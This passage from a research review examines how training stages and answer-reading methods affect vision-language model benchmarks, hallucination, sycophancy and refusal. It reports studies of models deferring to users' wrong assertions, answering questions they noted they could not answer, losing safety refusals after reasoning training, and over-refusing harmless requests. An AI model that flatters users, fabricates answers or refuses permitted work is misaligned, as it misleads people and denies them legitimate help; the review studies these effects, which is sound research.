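Failure to refuse does not help compare the stages, because every InternVL3.5 checkpoint answered between 99.5% and 100% of the impossible questions. Other models did better on these questions, with error rates of 68.5% for GPT-5 and 88% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The severity score has more room to change, but for the 38B model it was 72.8 out of 100 both before instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning.

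On knowledge questions, the average rate of invented facts fell from 17.8% to 9.5% after instruction tuning by the main metric, but rose from 24.8% to 41.6% by one of the claim-level metrics. We can't safely draw a conclusion from either figure. The rise in sycophancy is more credible because it appears in all of these metrics.

### Is there an alignment tax?

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* attributes hallucination to reinforcement learning. On this view, models trained to seem helpful invent plausible answers when they should admit ignorance, and the loss of accuracy is an "alignment tax". The paper's results support only part of this explanation.

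Sycophancy rose after reinforcement learning at three of the four model sizes, but instruction tuning contributed about as much to the average rise and accounted for all of the rise at 30B. Overall hallucination did not clearly increase. Between instruction tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, its rate changed by +1.1 points at 8B, +1.1 at 14B, −0.9 at 30B and +1.2 at 38B, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 38B model's severity score improved slightly between pre-training and the finished model, from 27.1 to 26.4, although its sycophancy component worsened from 17.7 to 21.6.

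Results from a second model family, Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B, give the claim no more support, and the differences are all small. The reinforcement-learned version had a lower overall rate than the instruction-tuned one (37.5% against 39.6%) and about the same sycophancy (22% against 23%). With the model's thinking mode on, both rates were slightly higher after reinforcement learning.

Helpfulness is also an odd explanation for InternVL3.5, because Wang and colleagues designed its reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and reasoning scores did rise over the same stages. For the online stage, they kept questions that the model had answered correctly 20% to 80% of the time. A more likely cause may be that every such question has a correct answer, so the model gets a lot of practice giving answers but almost none rejecting premises. Nobody has tested this directly. One test would be to add questions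 with false premises to the reinforcement-learning set and reward the model for correcting them.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Work on text-only models also suggests that preference optimisation is not the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive checkpoints of three open models and found that it was largely present by the end of pre-training and instruction tuning. Preference optimisation often changed it little. This may be because of the training data. In two of the three families, preference data were about as sycophantic on average as instruction data, but there were far more instruction data. The four most sycophantic datasets for every model were also instruction-tuning sets. These findings fit the InternVL3.5 results, in which preference optimisation added the least.

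The answer also depends on how researchers define sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) summarises an anonymous study that distinguishes deferring to a view stated in the prompt from abandoning a correct answer when the user merely challenges it. Giving in to a bare challenge was largely absent from the pre-trained models in which the researchers could measure it, but present after post-training. UniHall's questions contain a false premise from the start, which may be why the pre-trained checkpoints tested on it already show some sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews an earlier comparison of 17 text models, in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy but training for reasoning made models more resistant to it. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on InternVL3.5 at three sizes, so its effect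 probably depends on the training recipe.

In vision-language models, sycophancy can be partly a perception problem, because a model that perceives the image poorly has weaker grounds for its answer. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) added a mildly worded user opinion to yes/no questions about images. Every model changed more than 10% of its answers, and lowering the image resolution made the models less confident and more easily swayed. But in InternVL3.5 sycophancy rose while object errors stayed level or fell, so worse perception is unlikely to explain the rise.

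Deference can also affect the reasoning itself. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and Siauw, 2026) had a user assert a wrong answer to multimodal reasoning models and scored the written reasoning as well as the final answer. On pathology images, after several turns of pressure, up to 95.7% of one model's reasoning chains were sycophantic. The study did not compare training stages, but it matters for interpreting other studies because a wrong chain of reasoning can look like a failure to reason when the model would have reasoned correctly without the user's remark.

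### Does preference optimisation make answers depend more on the image?

Preference optimisation could reduce hallucination by making the model rely more on what it sees, but the standard loss does not require this. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference for the chosen response $y_c$ over the rejected response $y_r$ into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, m)}{\pi(y_r \mid x, m)} = \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)} + [\ell(y_c) - \ell(y_r)]$$

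Here $x$ is the question, $m$ is the image, and $\ell(y)$ is how much the image raises the log-probability of response $y$. Suppose the chosen answer to a chart question is "30 units" and the rejected one is "20 units". Training can widen the gap between them by making "30 units" more likely for that wording whatever the chart shows. This increases only the text term, but it still lowers the loss.

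Feng and colleagues took 200 images and made a copy of each with the most informative parts masked. They then compared the language model's vectors at the last token for intact and masked images. The two sets of vectors largely overlapped in LLaVA, and still did after direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard preference optimisation method. LLaVA had already gone through instruction tuning, so this is evidence about preference optimisation alone. The evidence is also fairly indirect, because images differ a great deal from one another and the overlap could hide a consistent shift between each image and its masked copy.

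*mDPO* (2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images scored about the same or slightly better on MMHalBench, a hallucination test. MMHalBench has only 96 questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the images, but probably not a large one.

To fix this, Feng and colleagues add a second loss term that rewards the model for giving the chosen response a higher probability with the intact image than with the masked one. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the combined method cut the hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 54% to 36%, and on AMBER, a test of image descriptions, from 36.4% to 10.3%. But the descriptions also mentioned fewer of the objects actually present, 46.7% instead of 51.0%, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a more conservative strategy. To rule out shorter answers as the cause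 of the improvement, they compared the model's recall with that of two rival methods, but not with LLaVA's before training. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from caution, which is a change in alignment behaviour. Scores on two general image benchmarks rose by 2 to 3 points, so perception may also have improved slightly.

The choice of preference data seems to matter more than whether preferences are used at all. In the same comparison, LLaVA-RLHF, which learned from human ratings, had a hallucination rate of 46.6% on AMBER, ten points higher than LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rate for RLAIF-V, which used ratings from open models, was 16.2%. The LLaVA-RLHF result looks more like an alignment tax than anything in the InternVL3.5 results, though the methods did not all start from the same model.

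Preference training can also change how much a model relies on the image without making that reliance more sensible. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes a model that strongly favoured whichever came second when an image and a text gave conflicting evidence. After DPO with 1,834 pairs that favoured the true answer over the one in a misleading image, the model relied less on the image when the image came second, but even more on the text when the text came second.

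### Learning to abstain and to refuse

Supervised tuning can produce high abstention scores without teaching a model to check the image. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) fine-tuned models to decline questions about a robot's surroundings that the available images could not answer. The tuned models had high precision and recall, but replacing the images with random ones, or training a model on the text alone, barely changed performance. The models had learned which wordings tend to go with unanswerable questions.

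Many abstention tests also ask a model outright whether a question is answerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that this measures whether the model can judge answerability when asked, not whether it would decline unprompted. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), three vision-language models almost never abstained under ordinary prompts. They abstained more when the prompt invited them to, but still answered most of the unanswerable questions.

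A model that fails to abstain may still have recognised that it lacks the information to answer. *Seeking in Space* (2026) had recent models explore a simulated space and then answer questions about it. In 37.4% of its episodes, Claude Opus noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. The scoring gave nothing for declining an answerable question, so guessing was the better strategy. GPT-6.1 Terra rejected 84.1% of the unanswerable questions. These results do not compare training stages, but they suggest that InternVL3.5's near-total failure to refuse may reflect habit as much as an inability to recognise impossible questions.

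Training on images can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) found that turning a language model into a vision-language model made it less safe even when the training data were harmless. Later training for reasoning can weaken refusal further. *SafeMLRM* (2025) compared four safety-aligned models with five reasoning versions derived from them by supervised tuning or reinforcement learning, and found that attacks on the reasoning versions succeeded about 26% more often. *Think in Safety* (2025) also found that safety declined, though less evidently on tests of whether models recognise a risk. However, *DeepSight* (2026) found that reasoning models were slightly safer on average than non-reasoning ones when the input included images, with safety rates of 56.3% and 53.8%.

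Answer format affects refusal too. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the same model with harmful questions about an image and with harmful requests to locate something in it. On one test set, the model refused 78.0% of the questions but only 9.7% of the location requests. Safety fine-tuning raised these figures to 92.9% and 96.5%. In a domain absent from the training data, refusal of location requests rose from 4.9% to 68.9%, so refusal generalised beyond the training examples.

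A model's refusal rate can also rise because it refuses harmless requests along with harmful ones. Before safety fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21% of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal. It refused 64% after tuning on one safety dataset and 95% after tuning on another.

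## How the method of reading answers changes the score

A benchmark score depends partly on the *readout*, the procedure that turns a model's output into the answer to be marked. The format account explains a gain from instruction tuning only if the pre-trained checkpoint often has the right answer in a form that the readout misses, and tuning fixes the form. Researchers can measure both conditions, but most studies of readouts examine only tuned models.

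### Four common readouts

Often the model writes a reply and a program searches the text for an answer. These programs vary in strictness. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), a study of visual question answering (VQA), requires an exact match, so "A." is marked wrong even when A is the correct option. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) accepts a tagged letter or a final line such as "The answer is A", but rejects "Therefore, option D is the correct choice" even when D is correct. Other benchmarks use a language model to find the answer. *SEAM* (2025) does so only when its rules fail. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) instructs the language model not to solve the question itself, and counts a reply without an identifiable answer as wrong.

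Searching the text for an answer usually favours the tuned model, which has had more practice at answering in the requested form. The size of the advantage depends on the marking program. On MATH-500, a text-only mathematics test, Munjal and colleagues found that the tuned Llama3-70B beat its pre-trained checkpoint by 7.2 points under one program and by 3.6 under another. A strict method of reading answers can also hurt a tuned model. Rosenthal and colleagues let each model write only as many tokens as the longest option label contains, so a model that tuning had taught to reason first would run out of tokens before giving its answer.

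A second method does not use a written reply. For a yes/no question, a program compares the scores the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token and takes the higher one. Every question then has an answer, which helps a pre-trained checkpoint that would otherwise start describing the picture. But this method can misjudge a tuned model that normally explains its reasoning before answering, because the program reads the scores before the model has generated that reasoning.

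The program can also compare the scores of option letters. In the sales chart example, the model must then work out that sales rose by 30 units and connect 30 with the letter C. Tuning on multiple-choice questions trains models to match answers to letters, as does pre-training on exam questions. The program can avoid letters by scoring the wording of each option and picking the most probable, after adjusting for length. Rosenthal and colleagues tried this on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require general knowledge. LLaVA-1.5 scored 12.3% when it had to write a letter and 68.2% when the program scored the wording. Qwen2.5-VL did better with letters, scoring 87.9% compared with 74.9% for wording, so neither method is fairer for every model.

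Finally, a judge model can compare a free-form reply with the reference answer and accept a correct answer in any wording. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which trains models of about half a billion parameters, uses a judge for five tests because exact matching mixes reading accuracy with format compliance. Its ranking of models stayed the same under three judges. A judge removes much of the advantage a tuned model gets from following the expected format, but it may have biases. Rosenthal and colleagues caution that their judge came from the same family as some of the models it scored.

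Asking for free-form answers instead of option letters can change the ranking of models almost completely. Rosenthal and colleagues ranked seven models both ways and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The value was 0.67 on V*Bench, a test with high-resolution images, but only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the task itself, since a model without options can't work by elimination.

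### Splitting a gain into format and accuracy

A simple formula shows how much of a gain could come from format:

$$S = v \cdot c + (1 - v) \cdot g$$

Here $S$ is the score, $v$ is the share of answers the readout can read, $c$ is the accuracy on those answers, and $g$ is the average credit for the rest. Many benchmarks give no credit for an unreadable answer, so $g = 0$ for them.

Suppose the readout can read 75% of a pre-trained checkpoint's answers, and 80% of those are right. The checkpoint scores 0.75 × 0.80 = 60.0%. After tuning, the readout can read 99% of the answers and 81% of those are right, for a score of 80.2%. The gain of 20.2 points splits into two parts:

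$$S_t - S_b = (v_t - v_b)\,c_b + v_t\,(c_t - c_b)$$

The subscripts stand for the tuned model and the pre-trained (base) checkpoint. The first part, 0.24 × 0.80, is 19.2 points and comes from format. The second, 0.99 × 0.01, is 1.0 point and comes from better answers. Almost none of a reported 20-point gain would then come from improved perception or reasoning.

This split assumes that the unreadable questions were no harder for the checkpoint than the others. That may be false, because a model may be more likely to give an unreadable answer when it can't solve the question. If the checkpoint had chosen the right answer to only 40% of the unreadable questions, a perfect readout would have raised the pre-trained score to 70%, and format would explain about half of the gain. If the marking program instead replaced each unreadable answer with a random guess among four letters, $g$ would be 0.25,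 and the same two models would score 66.3% and 80.4%, reducing the gain to 14.2 points.

### The same models under four readouts

The most direct test of readouts so far keeps everything else about the model fixed. In November 2026, Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, took frozen models, meaning models whose weights never changed, and asked each of them 500 questions from POPE, a test of whether a named object is in a picture. They used the harder "adversarial" version. For each question, they computed a margin:

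$$m = \max_{t \in Y} \ell(t) - \max_{t \in N} \ell(t)$$

Here $\ell(t)$ is the model's score for starting its answer with token $t$, and $Y$ and $N$ are the sets of tokens that count as "yes" and "no". A positive margin means yes. The four readouts use different token sets, and the last two also change the prompt. The bare readout compares only lowercase "yes" and "no". The surface readout adds other spellings, such as capitalised ones. The typed readout lists "A. yes" and "B. no" in the prompt and compares the letters, and the reversed readout swaps the two options.

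| Model | Bare | Surface | Typed | Reversed | Typed minus bare (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8 | 75.0 | 51.6 | 44.6 | −20.2 (−27.6 to −13.2) |
| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 49.8 | −16.4 (−20.8 to −11.8) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 86.0 | +1.8 (−0.4 to +4.0) |

The two smaller models scored much lower when they had to choose a letter, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score hardly changed. A separately configured run of SmolVLM-500M also scored 22.2 points lower. One question asked SmolVLM-256M whether a picture contained a couch, and the correct answer was no. The bare readout gave "yes" a probability of 0.1%, and the model wrote "No." With typed options, the probability of "yes" was 88%.

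The smallest model, SmolVLM-256M, seems to have had trouble connecting letters with the options they stood for. In an earlier run, swapping the options changed its answer on 401 of 500 questions. On those questions it picked the same letter both times, so its choice mostly didn't depend on what the letter stood for. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its answer on only 7 of 487 questions.

A small change in the average can hide many changes underneath. Zeng and colleagues also tested 104 yes/no questions from ChartQA. Between the bare and typed readouts, SmolVLM-500M went from wrong to right on 40 questions and from right to wrong on 39. In total, 79 answers changed correctness for a net gain of one question, or about one point. (The results table in *RAMP* gives 1.9 points, or two questions, so one of the counts is slightly off.)

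This result is weak evidence that different readouts bring out different abilities, because the model's accuracy was between 52% and 55% under both, close to what guessing would give. Even a model that could not read the charts at all would change most of its answers if it leaned heavily towards "yes" under one readout and "no" under the other. The result is still a good reason to check individual questions.

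The gaps between models matter more for the question of tuning. Qwen2.5-VL-3B led TinyLLaVA-1.1B by 2.8 points under the bare readout and by 21.0 under the typed one. If a pre-trained checkpoint handled letters as badly as TinyLLaVA did, and tuning fixed this, a multiple-choice benchmark would show a large gain with little change in perception. *RAMP* does not show whether this happens, because it does not compare pre-trained with tuned checkpoints. Its largest model has 3 billion parameters, and its main results cover only the first token of an answer. Another run of SmolVLM-256M with different numerical precision and image processing gave a drop of 14.4 points instead of 20.2, so the exact figures also depend on the set-up.

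### How often readouts fail on current models

Unreadable answers are now uncommon in tuned models. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,548 Vietnamese exam, driving and IQ questions. Its program could extract a valid option from an average of 99.3% of answers for five proprietary models and 95.1% for ten open ones. The open models' average score was 37.4%. If their unreadable answers were right as often as the others, reading them all would have raised that score by only about 2 points.

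Individual models can differ from the average, though. Llama-4-Maverick scored 38.4% and the smaller Llama-4-Scout 49.1%, but the program could extract an option from only 77.1% of Maverick's replies. Dividing each model's score by its extraction rate gives accuracies on readable answers of 49.7% for Maverick and 51.9% for Scout, so most of the 10.7-point gap may come from answer format. When Dang and colleagues gave the question as text instead of inside the image, the two models scored 52.1% and 52.6%. This fits the format explanation, although the change also made the questions easier to read.

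Automatic extraction also agrees well with human readers. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) checked this on MMStar, a multiple-choice test designed to require the image. The extracted letter matched the one a person would infer in 99.7% of replies from InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% from GPT-4o. But prompt wording could still change accuracy by up to 15%. The 1-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 scored 50.0% with the simplest of 61 prompts, but averaged 43.6% across the set with the extremes removed. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the simplest prompt than on average, so using that prompt for both would have favoured the small model.

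Rosenthal and colleagues measured readability as *coverage*, the share of answers that are valid option labels. They asked the same questions in 48 formats by varying the labels (such as A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around them and the separator between options. They also rotated the order of the options to cancel any preference for a position. Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL had nearly 100% coverage throughout, and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that failures to follow the answer instruction contribute only slightly to the differences between formats.

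That conclusion holds on average but not for every format. On A-OKVQA, with options separated by commas, LLaVA-OneVision scored 90.6% with labels such as (A) and 3.8% with labels such as (a). Coverage fell from 100% to 4.4%. Of the few readable answers, 87% were right, so by the formula above, format explains about 83 of the 87 lost points. Labels such as (a) are the standard for A-OKVQA, so a researcher who used the benchmark's defaults could have had this problem without noticing it.

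The same results also test the assumption about questions with unreadable answers. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on its readable answers was within a few points of its accuracy when every answer was readable, as the assumption requires. When LLaVA-1.5 was given options on separate lines, only 13.9% of its answers were readable with the default labels, and 88.6% of those were correct. With uppercase labels, all its answers were readable and 78.9% were correct. The questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered readably were probably easier than average, in which case the formula would exaggerate the effect of format for this model.

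### Valid labels can still be wrong because of format

The answer format can make a model choose the wrong option even when it writes a valid label. When Rosenthal and colleagues switched LLaVA-OneVision's option labels from uppercase letters to Roman numerals, with a dot after each label and options on separate lines, its accuracy on A-OKVQA fell from 91.1% to 59.9%, while coverage stayed above 99%. The images and questions were the same, but the drop appears in the formula as a fall in $c$, which readers could easily mistake for a loss of perception or reasoning.

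Some of these failures begin with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It may merge a bracket and a letter into one token, so the input never contains the letter as a separate token. Formats that caused this lowered average accuracy by 43 points for LLaVA-1.5, 31 for LLaVA-OneVision and 18 for Qwen2-VL. Accuracy did not fall for the newer Qwen2.5-VL or Phi-4, and Gemma-3's tokenizer never merged the bracket and letter.

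Newer models are less sensitive to format, but it still changes their scores. Across the 48 formats, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 72.7% and 81.7% on V*Bench, and GPT-5.2-mini between 67.6% and 71.8%. A gain of 3 or 4 points from tuning is smaller than either spread, so a researcher would need to see it in several formats before attributing it to perception or reasoning. All seven models in the main study were already tuned, so the results don't show how sensitive pre-trained checkpoints are.

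### What happens when training targets format

If answer format lowers scores, training a model to follow format instructions should raise them. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) observes that some general benchmarks mark correct content as wrong because the reply breaks an unstated format rule. The paper gives examples but does not report how often this happens.

They then built 13,547 training examples with explicit, checkable instructions. Some asked for a number after "Answer:" or to a set number of decimal places, and separate checks covered the answer's format and its value. They used these examples to train two instruction-tuned models with reinforcement learning. On their own test of instruction following, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct rose from 78.7% to 89.3% and InternVL3.5-8B from 64.6% to 87.6%. Average scores on nine tests of perception, knowledge and reasoning barely changed,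 from 66.8% to 67.2% for Qwen and from 63.7% to 63.4% for InternVL.

Xiao and colleagues attribute part of Qwen's small gain, which included 1.5 points on MMMU, to better answer extraction. But InternVL improved far more at following instructions and gained nothing overall. The most likely explanation is that both models already answered these benchmarks in a readable form. Better formatting may instead have helped while the training slightly weakened something else.

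*VisionPsy-Nano* gives evidence from an earlier point in training. Its starting checkpoint, nanoVLM-460M-8k, could already answer questions about images but was poor at following detailed instructions. The first stage was broad instruction tuning, and the second targeted particular weaknesses. MM-IFEval tests instruction following, and a judge scored the three tests listed below MM-IFEval.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | After broad tuning | After targeted tuning |
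|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IFEval | 20.2 | 17.0 | 42.9 |
| ChartQA | 70.4 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| TextVQA | 74.5 | 78.1 | 78.0 |
| DocVQA | 82.3 | 85.1 | 83.7 |
| Average of 17 tests | 54.9 | 60.0 | 61.3 |

Broad tuning raised scores on charts, documents and text in photographs, while instruction following got slightly worse. The judge accepted any wording, so answer format is unlikely to explain these gains. Targeted tuning then more than doubled the score on MM-IFEval, the instruction-following test, with little effect on the other three tests. The average across all 17 tests rose by 1.3 points, but MM-IFEval alone added 1.5, so the other 16 fell slightly on average. These results come from one very small model, and they don't separate better perception from better reasoning.

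Tuning can also make answers less readable. The same training raised the share of long replies that got stuck in repetition from 1.0% to 4.3%, and preference optimisation then lowered it to 0.3%. The problem did not show up in the 17 benchmarks, only in a separate test of 395 prompts that called for long answers.

### When format can explain a gain

Even when nearly all of a tuned model's answers can be extracted, its gains could still come from better answer format. Checking this requires the extraction rate before tuning, which is usually missing. InternVL3-8B's MMMU score, for example, rose from 52.4 for the pre-trained checkpoint to 62.7 for the finished model. Format would explain the whole gain if 16% of the checkpoint's answers were unreadable, assuming that unreadable answers earned nothing, that every answer from the finished model was readable, and that accuracy on readable answers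 stayed the same. For the smaller gain on ChartQA, 5% would be enough, which is about the failure rate of the open models in *VMMU*.

Answer format is a plausible explanation for almost any small gain, and for a large one when the pre-trained checkpoint often fails to give a valid answer or handles option letters badly. Format is a much less likely explanation when nearly all of the checkpoint's answers are readable and the gain persists across several label styles and when a judge scores the answers. If 97% of answers are readable and the rest get no credit, making every answer readable can add at most 3 points. Any further gain must come from choosing better answers, which includes matching letters to options more reliably.

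Changing how answers are read can't help a pre-trained checkpoint that misunderstands the prompt. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) instead instruction-tunes every checkpoint with the same recipe before measuring its abilities.

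## Comparisons after both models have learned the task format

One way to compare a pre-trained checkpoint with its instruction-tuned version is to give both the same practice on a task before testing them. If the tuned model led only because of its familiarity with the task and its answer format, the practice should close most of the gap. But practice can also teach the task itself, in which case the gap closes because the weaker model has learned something new. Researchers have tried giving practice through worked examples in the prompt, brief fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on the test questions. All the results below come from text-only models, so they are evidence about reasoning and answer format but not about perception.

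### Worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples are the mildest way to teach a model a task format, because they leave its weights unchanged. Eight examples removed most of the gap in Munjal and colleagues' grade-school mathematics results. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) made the comparison on many more tasks. They instruction-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models themselves, on 20,000 examples from 37 tasks, so they knew what the tuning data contained. They then ran 21 tests, including reading comprehension, translation, summarising and logic puzzles. They gave the tuned models no worked examples, and tested the pre-trained checkpoints both with and without them.

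These are some of the scores for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, averaged over three tuning runs:

| Test | Relation to the tuning data | Pre-trained, no examples | Pre-trained, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Included | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | Included | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | Similar tasks included | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
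| SocialIQA (social situations) | No similar tasks | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | No similar tasks | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | No similar tasks | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

Six of the 21 tests were unlike anything in the tuning data. On all six, the pre-trained checkpoint given examples scored slightly higher than the tuned model. On object tracking, both scored at chance level. The tuned model still scored much higher on MNLI, but it had trained on MNLI questions.

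Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pre-training limits what a tuned model can do, and that tuning extends its abilities mainly towards the tasks in the tuning data. They rely partly on a statistically significant correlation between the tuned model's scores and those of the pre-trained checkpoint with examples. For Llama-2-13B, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.68 across the 21 tests, where 1 would mean that both models found the same tests easy and hard. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same calculation gives about 0.46 for the checkpoint without examples, which scored at or below chance on nearly every test. The tests use different measures and have different chance levels, so even a model that can do none of them will have a somewhat similar pattern of scores. The six unfamiliar tests are better evidence for the conclusion.

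Another experiment varied the tuning data. Llama-2-13B scored 37.6% on MNLI after tuning only on text-generation tasks such as translation. It scored 51.2% after tuning on a broad mix without any tasks like MNLI, 56.5% when the mix included one similar task, and 64.8% when it included MNLI itself. The trend was not statistically significant, since the experiment covered very few tests. If the trend is real, tuning has some general benefit, and practice on closely related tasks adds to it.

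Tuning did not always make answers easier to mark. The tuned Mistral-7B often added extra text, and it sometimes printed every option with a check-mark emoji beside the one it chose. It scored 1.9% on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, while its pre-trained checkpoint scored 62.3% when given examples.

Examples in the prompt don't change a model's weights, so a model that succeeds with them must already have had most of the ability it needs. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have the ability but use the examples poorly. Even with examples, part of the gap between two models may still be due to format.

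### Fine-tuning on the task before the test

Fine-tuning gives both models much more practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced this method, later called train-before-test, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish training on the test questions, which is cheating, from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the test's tasks to choose training data. Developers train on the test task when they put question-answer data into pre-training, as the InternVL and Qwen teams do for their vision-language models.

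They tested 56 pre-trained text models and asked whether newer ones were better for the same amount of pre-training computation. Their statistical model of accuracy $A$ was

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in pre-training, $r$ is the score from guessing, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above $r$, and $\alpha$ is how fast they then rise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The lead of newer models at equal computation, $\theta$, was more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

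Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and $\theta$ became small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Two further checks support their explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned only some copies of the older models, those copies gained a lead much like that of the newer models, and fine-tuning all the copies further removed it. Newer models also had no apparent advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, which are normally scored using the wording of each answer rather than a letter choice, until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice form. The newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice questions in general, rather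 than memorising MMLU.

These results compare older with newer pre-trained models, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar findings for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Data from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, allow a direct comparison of pre-trained checkpoints with their tuned versions. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, with up to 50,000 training examples per benchmark. Their main finding is that rankings on different benchmarks then agreed much better, with the average Kendall's $\tau$ rising from 0.52 to 0.76.

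The 61 models include 24 pairs of a pre-trained checkpoint and its tuned version. In Zhang and colleagues' ranking for a question-answering benchmark, paired models were on average 12 places apart before the extra training and fewer than 5 places apart afterwards. For example, Qwen2.5-14B and its tuned version ranked 2nd and 24th before the extra training and 3rd and 4th afterwards. The pre-trained checkpoint ranked higher in 22 of the 24 pairs after the extra training, though many of the small differences could be due to chance. On this benchmark, instruction tuning apparently did not raise the score a model could reach after the extra training.

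Depending on the data, fine-tuning can equalise the models' ability as well as their familiarity with the task. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics, so the older models may have caught up on GSM8K by learning mathematics they didn't know. That explanation is less plausible for MMLU, because multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks would supply few of the facts that MMLU tests. The same problem would arise with images if the practice set contained thousands of charts. Both models would learn the answer format, but the pre-trained checkpoint could also learn to read charts, which would remove a real difference in perception.

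### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

A method from March 2026 needs almost no training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, give each model two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the first round, the model practises repeatedly on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what kind of response the test expects. In the second, it answers the test questions themselves, without access to the correct answers. It produces 32 responses to each question, and response $i$, with final answer $a_i$, earns the reward

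$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common of the 32 answers} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pre-trained mathematics model, and to versions that other developers had trained further with supervised tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The further-trained versions led by an average of 27 points before the extra practice, but by almost nothing afterwards. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, while a version with additional reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, which cut the gap from 49.4 points to 5.8.

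The fall in the second Llama score suggests a weakness in the comparison. Wang and Heckel took the "before" scores from other papers and measured the "after" scores themselves, so some of the change may come from different prompts or limits on response length. The near-zero starting score also suggests that the first model produced hardly any answers that could be scored.

To check whether the models were merely fitting the test questions, they trained several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same. Swapping the single labelled question for another changed the results by less than 1 point, whereas fine-tuning one model on different sets of 1,000 examples changed its MATH-500 score by more than 16 points.

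The first round matters most when the task is unfamiliar. On a test of diagnosing abdominal illnesses from patient records, a small Qwen model that skipped this round ended up answering "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. The reward reinforced the model's most common answer, even though that answer was often wrong.

It is less clear that the vanished gap was only an artefact of familiarity, the explanation Wang and Heckel suggest for many reported gains. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers vary widely, its most common answer is correct, and the second round can push its accuracy on that problem towards 100%. The model learns no new facts, but its greater reliability is a real improvement for users. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can produce the same improvement, so the second round may close the gap by giving the pre-trained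 model a short version of the training its rivals had already received.

One family of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after every model had learned the task format. These models were trained on worked solutions from a much stronger model, so their lead is some evidence that supervised training can improve reasoning beyond what familiarity with the test explains.

With majority voting, if a model consistently misreads the third bar of a sales chart as 60, most of its responses will give a rise of 20, and the reward will strengthen that wrong answer. This training could teach the answer format and make the subtraction more reliable, but it would leave consistent misreadings in place. It would therefore be less likely than supervised fine-tuning to hide a difference in perception.

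### Training chart skills separately

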